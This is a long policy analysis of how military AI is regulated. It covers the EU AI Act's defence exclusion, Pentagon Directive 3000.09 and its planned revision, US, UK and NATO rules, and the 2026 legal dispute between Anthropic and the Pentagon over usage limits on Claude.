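Suppose an army has drone software that spots people moving at night and flags likely fighters, and the border police borrow it to watch a land frontier and flag likely smugglers. The Act applies from the first police use. Under Recital 24, the police have to ensure that the tool complies. Under the Commission's draft, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can also take on the provider's duties.

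Whether software is high-risk under the Act depends on its exact use. Software that detects or identifies people for border control is high-risk, as is software that gives each traveller a risk score. A program that only counts crossings to plan staffing is not high-risk, nor is one that the police use solely for search and rescue. If the police also use the rescue program for border control, it is high-risk.

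The police would need to test the tool again, even if it had worked well for the army. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of the people it should find and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everybody else. Near a front line where half the people moving at night are enemy soldiers, 90 per cent of its flags would be correct. At a border where one person in 1,000 is a smuggler, fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

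In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that a test at this point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data or trained the model. Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that military training data may fail civilian standards. If the army's data are secret, the police may have to choose between building a new tool and signing documents that they cannot verify.

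The timetable weakens the protection further. If the police started using the tool before 2 December 2027, they would probably have until August 2030 to meet the high-risk duties, because the Act gives public authorities extra time for systems already in use. The bans apply in the meantime, but they cover only a few practices.

Some military technology moves into civilian use. Besliu's example is Corsight's facial recognition software, which an Israeli military intelligence unit has used to help identify potential targets. Corsight advertises that the software can recognise people from less than half a face. Slijper worries about what will happen to people whom such software misidentifies once it is used outside the military. Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. Its articles do not, but Recital 24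 discusses them at length. The Act has no way to detect when a military system passes to non-military users.

### General-purpose models

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems", while two nearby exclusions, for scientific research and for testing before release, cover "AI systems or AI models". The difference matters because the Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models that a company can build into a targeting program. Read literally, the military exclusion exempts the program but not the model inside it. Constantin (2026) therefore overstates the exclusion in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* by writing that the Act "excludes defence entirely".

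A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has the same duties even when an army becomes a customer. It must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. EU-OSHA's guide to the Act (2024) lists the annexes that set out the documentation. Free and open-source models get some exemptions.

Providers of the most powerful models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model against deliberate misuse, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

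Even so, the public learns little from these duties about what an army does with a model. The provider describes the model in general and does not have to measure how often it suggests a wrong target in a particular army's software. If a model contributed to an unlawful strike, its provider might have to report this as a serious incident. But the provider would first have to find out, and the government concerned would almost certainly object on grounds of national security.

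The Act is less clear about models that a company builds only for armies. Its wording does not exclude them, but a government could argue that the opening clause of Article 2(3) protects its powers over national security, and that the recital's reasons apply to models just as well. A court might agree, because it would be odd to regulate a model more strictly than the weapon that contains it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly, so keeping a military model private may not exempt it. A model that an American company supplies only to US agencies would normally be outside the Act, because it never reaches the EU market.

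The literal reading is probably right for ordinary commercial models, where it matters most. Their providers already do this work for civilian customers, so a military customer adds no obvious burden.

### National security and the EU's court

Vogiatzoglou's main legal criticism is that the exclusion arguably contradicts a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the retention of communications data, the Court held that states could rely on the national security exception only for their own activities, and that EU law applied when they imposed duties on private companies in an area it covered. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, since it excludes private companies as well as intelligence services.

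One weakness of the criticism is that the Court was interpreting existing privacy law, which already applied to telecoms companies. It did not decide that the EU had to regulate every company that works for a security service, and legislators are probably free to give a new law a narrower scope. The rulings would matter more if a government used the exclusion for something other than national security. The Court has also held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying a measure protects national security.

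Deciding what counts as national security is difficult. The Court's definition covers serious threats to a state's basic structures, such as terrorism, while public security covers more general risks of disorder and crime. The AI Act applies to AI used for public security but not to AI used only for national security. A program that detects drones over an airport may detect a careless hobbyist's drone one day and a hostile state's the next, but its developer has to decide whether the Act applies before selling it.

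Rights groups fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover policing and borders. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* reports a concern that police could use it to get around the Act's bans. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give some protection, because they place AI for police work within the Act, along with the activities of the EU's border agency, Frontex, and its police agency, Europol. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* interprets them as favouring a narrow view of the exclusions, and notes that fines for breaking a ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. However, the guidelines do not bind courts, and governments have no common definition of national security.

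Under the Commission's 2026 draft, the Act still covers a tool that police share with an intelligence service. The tool is high-risk if the police use it for a listed purpose, but the intelligence service has no duties as a deployer.

### The case for leaving armies out

Defenders of the exclusion can point out that rules already govern the software armies buy. Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, told Besliu that defence systems must meet "de facto mandatory" standards for procurement, certification and operation. Some of these are stricter than civilian standards.

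There are also practical reasons for the exclusion. Civilian inspectors would need security clearances and technical knowledge that few of them have. A public register of targeting systems would help an enemy. In a war, an army may have to update its software within days to counter a new kind of jamming, and people could die while it waits for an outside assessment.

These are good reasons not to apply the Act unchanged, but weaker reasons to have no EU rule at all, because the Act already allows for secrecy elsewhere. Police and border forces register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the database. Legislators could have required armies to do something similar for systems that affect the use of force, with security-cleared national inspectors and an exception for urgent updates.

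Member states would still have objected that defence was their responsibility, and they would probably have won. Their national rules may also work better than a weak European compromise. But outsiders cannot easily compare those rules, because many of an army's requirements for suppliers are in contracts and classified specifications.

### What EU law still covers

Data protection law can still apply where the AI Act does not. Data protection law has its own exception for national security, but according to Vogiatzoglou the Court's 2020 ruling limits that exception to what governments do themselves. If an intelligence service runs AI on records that an internet provider collected, EU privacy law may therefore protect the people concerned. This protection is relevant to AI that analyses phone records or faces, but hardly to ammunition forecasts, which contain almost no personal data.

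The EU also restricts the joint military research and development it pays for through the European Defence Fund. The fund's 2021 regulation bars support for weapons that international law prohibits and for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. The Commission screens proposals for ethical problems before it signs a grant.

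This limit is legally binding and is one of the few in EU law that use the term "meaningful human control". But the regulation does not define the term. It requires only that such control be possible, applies to strikes against people, and exempts early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. A government can also develop the same weapon with its own money.

Compliance with the limit is also hard to check once a project ends. Besliu describes two projects supported by the fund. FaRADAI received €18 million for AI that adapts to settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN received €13.5 million to automate the response to cyber incidents on military networks. No EU institution tracks what happens to such systems after the projects finish. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is an instrument for research and development only.

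The European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on military equipment, has offered guidance instead. In May 2025 it published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper by a working group of governments, companies and researchers. The paper covers how to test military AI, how people should work with it and which civilian standards armies could adopt. It can help defence ministries write their own rules, but they do not have to follow it, and the agency has no inspectors.

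### Carve-outs in Strasbourg and Washington

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments may choose whether to apply it to national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights law, and their democratic institutions. The AI Act's exclusion has no such condition, although the same human rights treaties bind EU states anyway. Vogiatzoglou finds the AI convention's national security exemption particularly hard to justify for the Council of Europe, because its European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security from its scope.

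The United States defines its exclusion differently. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and maintain human oversight. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, which by statute include classified systems, systems used to command military forces and systems that form part of a weapon. The statute also includes systems critical to military missions, except those used for routine business applications such as logistics.

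An unclassified ammunition forecaster could therefore fall under the American civilian rules even when an army runs it, whereas the EU would exclude it if its only purpose were military. Under the American rules, the Pentagon does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses, as other agencies do. The stricter duties apply only when an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A forecast of rifle rounds for a training base probably would not meet that test, so the Army would have few extra duties, much like a European retailer with a similar program.

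## Rules that defence ministries set for themselves

Most of the detailed rules on military AI come from the ministries that use it. The best known are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires testing for weapons with autonomous functions and senior approval for some of them. The directive does not cover software that forecasts ammunition needs and barely covers software that proposes targets.

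### Who selects the target

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons systems in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 because technology, the department's structure and the security environment had changed, but kept its core the same. The directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

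The Department of Defense's current *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself once activated. This includes "operator-supervised" systems, in which an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

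The 2012 definition referred to a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but the glossary defines an operator as "a person".

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should state more clearly how narrow a target group has to be. The directive is clearer on this than the article suggests, since it rules out a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. But the article also describes a case that the definition doesn't settle, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, they may no longer be attacking the group that the commander selected, in which case the swarm is acting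 as an autonomous weapon and should have had senior approval.

The classification also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, even though the weapon may be capable of more. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone from the defence company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still decides whether it attacks. A change of settings or orders can move such a drone from one category to the other, with no visible change to the hardware.

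The table applies the directive to some systems from earlier sections and to one hypothetical drone.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it require senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly Resupply Model | No | No |
| Maven Smart System, with people choosing the targets | Apparently not | No |
| Missile homing in on a target that a person selected | Yes | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | Yes | No, if an operator supervises it |
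| Drone that searches for tanks and attacks them by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". The United States told other governments in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

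There is a good reason for the standard to adapt to the situation: a Patriot crew facing twenty missiles cannot judge each one, while a planner preparing to strike a building usually has time to find out who uses it. But this flexibility also makes the standard very hard to fail. The directive sets no minimum time for a check and does not list what an officer should look at, so an investigator could not use either to show that a 30-second check was too short.

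A commander can also exercise some judgement in advance by limiting a drone to one valley, one hour and one set of targets, even if nobody approves the attack itself. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that an operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. This is wrong about the directive, much of which explains how to get approval for weapons that work without an operator in the loop. It may be right about what the United States has fielded. Just Security found no report of an American offensive weapon operating fully autonomously, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has none.

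### What the testers have to show

The testing requirements apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Testers must check the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for new instructions. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself.

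That last requirement addresses the kind of confusion that led Patriot to shoot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

The directive also covers changes made after the first round of operational testing. Engineers describe a system by its operating states and the ways it can move between them. A simplified launcher that can be on standby or ready, in semi-automatic or automatic mode, has four states and 12 possible moves between them. The move from automatic-standby to automatic-ready led to the F/A-18's loss. If an update adds a third mode, there are six states and 30 possible moves. The directive therefore states that such a change may require testers to examine the whole system again.

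The rules do not specify how reliable a weapon must be. Testers have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and the glossary adds that meeting this requirement does not mean never engaging targets. Proving a very low error rate takes many trials. In 2003, Patriot had about one wrongful engagement in 20,000 sorties. To be 95 per cent confident that a new system would do better, testers would need about 60,000 independent encounters without a mistake. They would have to simulate nearly all of them, so the result would depend on how well the simulation represents faulty transponders and tired crews.

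The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation oversees much of this work. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the department's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. A cut that large could weaken the directive more than most changes to its wording.

### Two reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

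In the first review, the officials mostly examine the design and plans. They verify that the weapon will allow for human judgement, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second review, they look for evidence that the weapon and its training work in practice. Someone must be monitoring the data and surroundings for changes that could cause failures, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

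Approval doesn't carry over to a substantially different version of a system. Changes to its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures can trigger a new review. A rule like this might have helped when the Army adapted Safeguard's engagement logic for Patriot, which had to work among friendly aircraft.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
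- supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people
- supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again against equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Golden Dome may not clearly fit the second exemption. The directive describes the exempted use as "local defense" and allows the interceptor to be located away from the base it protects. An interceptor in orbit defending a military headquarters might therefore qualify, but a shield over a whole continent is hard to call local, and a city is not obviously an installation. The safer reading is that Golden Dome's automatic modes need senior approval, though the Pentagon could widen the exemption to cover them.

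The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews when a military need is urgent. A waiver does not remove the separate requirements to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. The directive sets no time limit on waivers, and a war that creates an urgent need may last for years.

### Software that is not a weapon

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Because of the last exclusion, the Army can use a machine-learning program to decide how much ammunition a base should hold without testing it under these rules. The Air Force's storage planner is also exempt, even though a wrong entry in it could put explosives too close together.

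The directive is harder to apply to targeting software. It mentions software that identifies or prioritises possible targets, but only as a function of a weapon system. Maven runs on headquarters computers and passes its results to many different weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

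Relabelling Maven as a weapon would probably not trigger the senior review. The Pentagon would probably class it as semi-autonomous as long as a person selects the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Relabelling would still impose testing duties and require clear controls, which might at least let an officer see that the database entry behind a target was ten years old.

A provision in the House Armed Services Committee's 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who calls this a "big change". He says planning used to involve many specialists who checked one another's work, but it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached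 its plan.

The House wording would clearly include Maven. Whether it would include an ammunition forecast depends on where the forecast appears. In a depot it only affects the next delivery, but on a targeting screen it arguably influences a decision on using force.

### Memorandum 11

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies and has four pillars:

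- adoption: agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay
- adaptation: they should build on commercial and open-source technology where they can
- assurance: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must make sure that no supplier can switch off or materially alter a system without the government's knowledge and approval
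- accountability: commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Both are useful engineering goals, but neither definition mentions a person's judgement before force is used. If a drone attacks the wrong truck and the drone's crew then grounds the rest of the fleet, the fleet was controllable in the memorandum's sense, even though the correction came too late to protect the truck's driver. A perfectly steerable system would also pursue its given objective if that objective were badly chosen.

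The memorandum repealed the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its associated guidance. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises the 2024 memorandum as prioritising AI safety, security and talent and setting up frameworks for responsible use. A companion framework had banned some uses and required risk assessments, testing and trained human overseers for "high-impact" uses. These duties applied whether or not the software was part of a weapon, so they could cover some systems that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

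A replacement may come from a less noticed order in the same memorandum, which gave officials 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems. The policy must include reporting requirements and be as consistent as appropriate with the civilian rules in Memorandum M-25-21. Those rules use a test based on how far an AI's output determines decisions about people's rights or safety. A policy that faithfully copied this test would probably do more to regulate Maven than any likely change to Directive 3000.09. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never be public.

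### An update due in September

The 90-day deadline, counted from 5 June, fell on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December, so outsiders can still examine only the 2023 text. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued something internally. The defence act for 2024 requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress could know more than the public does.

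The memorandum contains little detail about what will change. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the four pillars, and the Pentagon must review it every year. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or remove the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also made the less familiar argument that American forces depend on access to allies' bases and airspace, which a government might withdraw if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An enemy could try to cause such an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

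Gallego asked six questions, including whether host governments receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support software, which a revision limited to weapons would not cover. He wanted answers by 26 June. The week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back and that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war.

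In arguing for speed, the administration complains that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept deploying AI with little regard for human oversight. The memorandum offers no evidence for the claim about competitors, but the worry about delay is reasonable, since new jamming can force an army to update its software quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date six months later. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

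Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and co-wrote the study of automation bias in aircraft identification, is less worried about the update than Gallego is. He trusts the armed forces to insist on weapons that work, and he thinks the current text already adapts to new technology. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid unreliable weapons, but this self-interest protects best against failures that soldiers see often, and wrongful engagements are rare. The Army trusted Patriot too much for more than a decade after the Gulf War.

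Urgent cases don't require a weaker directive either, because the deputy secretary can already waive the senior reviews, and an update could add a quick route for software fixes that don't change a weapon's targets or operating environment.

### What Congress has required

The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, did more to organise the Pentagon's thinking about AI than to restrict how the Pentagon uses it. Its clearest new check is on waivers of the directive's requirements. According to AGORA, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, giving its reasons, a description of the weapon and how long it expects the waiver to last. It can put this information in a classified annex.

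The act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee to write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, up to artificial general intelligence (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI notes that the provision gives the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and worries that its busy members will delegate the work to people with less authority. Under section 1533, a separate team will assess AI models. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for this section, considers it an important precedent.

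Some of the act's security rules are more binding. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write standards for protecting AI against cyber and physical attack, and Lawfare notes that these will become requirements in all relevant contracts. The standards address part of Gallego's worry about enemy manipulation.

The same act mainly encourages depots and workshops to adopt AI. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists two pilot programmes for commercial AI in logistics. It also lists pilots for vehicle maintenance, which the services had to launch within 90 days. Pilots are a sensible way to begin, particularly if the services publish the results.

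The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its draft for 2027. The draft would write the directive's standard of human judgement and its review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish them with a memo. According to Liang, systems would also have to allow human supervision, include a way to stop an engagement and a fail-safe for manual control, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they happen more often than disasters and provide data without loss of life.

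The draft would also prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is stronger than section 1638 of the 2025 act, which only states a policy. But the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting, and the words Liang quotes do not cover the software that would alert a president that an attack had begun.

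Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly would in effect override the president's order by keeping people involved. But the key phrase in the committee's text is still "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon already considers compatible with autonomous weapons, so it would be an exaggeration to call the draft a ban on removing people from lethal decisions. According to Liang, the committee largely endorses such weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The more important change is that the rule would become law and there would be records when something went wrong.

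The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate committee approved its version in June by 18 votes to 9, and the House passed its own on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had differences to settle. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes requirements for autonomy in uncrewed ships and a pilot programme on data security for AI. The Senate committee's announcement does not mention lethal force or nuclear launch, so the provisions on them may not have survived. The House had wanted to leave the Pentagon more discretion.

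### A command for autonomous weapons

While Congress was negotiating, Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, an organisation that will want many more of these weapons. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technological change. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

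A new combatant command of this kind needs legislation, and the Pentagon planned to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December. According to the same memo, if Congress passes no law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress therefore has limited leverage over how the command starts work, though it still controls the funding.

Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command's weapons because it covers every part of the department, but it assigns the duties to test weapons and submit them for senior review to the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command. Other combatant commands mainly have to use weapons as approved. If the new command can buy its own drones, an updated directive should give it the same testing and review duties, and someone outside the command should judge whether its weapons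 are ready.

### Britain's broader rulebook

Britain's Ministry of Defence has set rules for AI in general, not only for weapons, in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*. They apply across the ministry and the armed forces, and cover software that forecasts ammunition needs as well as drones. The current version dates from 13 November 2024.

Each main defence organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it follows the ministry's ethical principles. Teams assess the ethical risks of their projects, and riskier projects need more senior approval. A tool that orders rifle rounds can therefore go ahead with little formality, while one that helps select targets should go to officials with the authority to refuse it. New weapons also need the legal review that the law of war requires.

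The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the wording of several countries' standards. The British publication calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the ministry's wider policy calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. Tying involvement to context brings the British standard close to the American one, since each country's defence ministry decides what the context requires.

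The British approach suits arsenal management better, because it at least makes someone responsible for an error in a stock forecast or a storage plan. Its main weakness is that the responsible officer belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and may have to justify delaying a project to the superiors who asked for it. The ministry has a panel of outside ethics advisers, but they can only advise. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to widen the panel's remit and adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition, which makes it harder for Parliament to check whether Britain is keeping its promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons.

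### NATO, China and Russia

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised its AI strategy in July 2024. Under the principle on responsibility, allies should use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", nearly the same wording as in the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. Shared language helps allies discuss a system they use together, such as NATO's version of Maven, but the principles do not allow NATO to inspect a member's software, and each government decides for itself how to apply them.

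Outsiders know far less about the Chinese and Russian rules. China has published position papers that favour human control, including its 2025 white paper, but no internal directive comparable to the American one appears to be public. Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for weapons with AI in 2022 and later shared it at the United Nations. The concept commits the armed forces, in general terms, to human responsibility and international law. Both governments may well have detailed procedures, since every army wants to prevent its drones from attacking its own troops. But outsiders cannot tell whether an engineer in either country has the authority to delay a weapon that fails its tests.

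This secrecy also weakens the American argument from competition, because the Pentagon cannot show that its reviews put it at a disadvantage unless it can show what its rivals' rules are.

### Who checks, who can stop it and what the public sees

The people who check American autonomous weapons all work for the Pentagon. The service that develops a weapon tests it, the operational test director may oversee the tests, and three senior officials review the results. They have the clearances and expertise that outsiders usually lack. But the service also makes the first judgement on whether its weapon needs senior review. It has to document its reasons and can ask a departmental working group for advice, but a borderline drone could still avoid senior review if its developers class it as semi-autonomous. Having the working group examine a random sample of these decisions would be a simple remedy.

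Any of the three reviewers can stop a weapon from reaching the field by withholding approval, and only the deputy secretary can then set the review aside. Once a supervised weapon is in use, its operator must be able to end an engagement. A commander can refuse a target that Maven proposes, but the directive makes nobody responsible for suspending the software when its recommendations prove unreliable. Forecasting tools have even fewer safeguards, although a bad forecast causes harm slowly enough for someone to intervene.

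The public can read the directive, which is more than most countries offer, but cannot see how the Pentagon applies it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews of particular weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on any of them. Congress gets more information than the public. It receives notices of waivers, and the defence act for 2025 requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029.

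Some secrecy about individual weapons is justified, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its own. That reason does not apply to totals, so the Pentagon could publish each year how many weapons it reviewed, how many it rejected or sent back, and how many waivers were still in force. Ten approvals and no rejections would give Congress a good reason to ask whether the reviews were a formality, but would not prove it, since weak projects may drop out before they reach senior officials.

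## Suppliers' limits on military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells AI to armed forces can also write rules for its use into the contract. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to cut all ties with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop two such rules. The rules barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

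### How the dispute unfolded

The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes emails and memos from both sides. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always ruled out the two disputed uses.

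In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also wrote that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

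Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

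Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that current technology could not handle some uses safely.

At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

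Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days. The order therefore covered supply and maintenance software as well as weapons, although neither of Anthropic's two limits concerned supply or maintenance.

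### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 of the defence code lets the secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, gives a similar power, and challenges to its use go to the federal appeals court in Washington. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

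In March, the California court suspended the measures challenged there, and on 27 August it ruled against the government. It found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. It also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, since his notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures and the risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

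The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for seeing a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, summarise the reasoning as leaving it to the secretary to balance the risks of new technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

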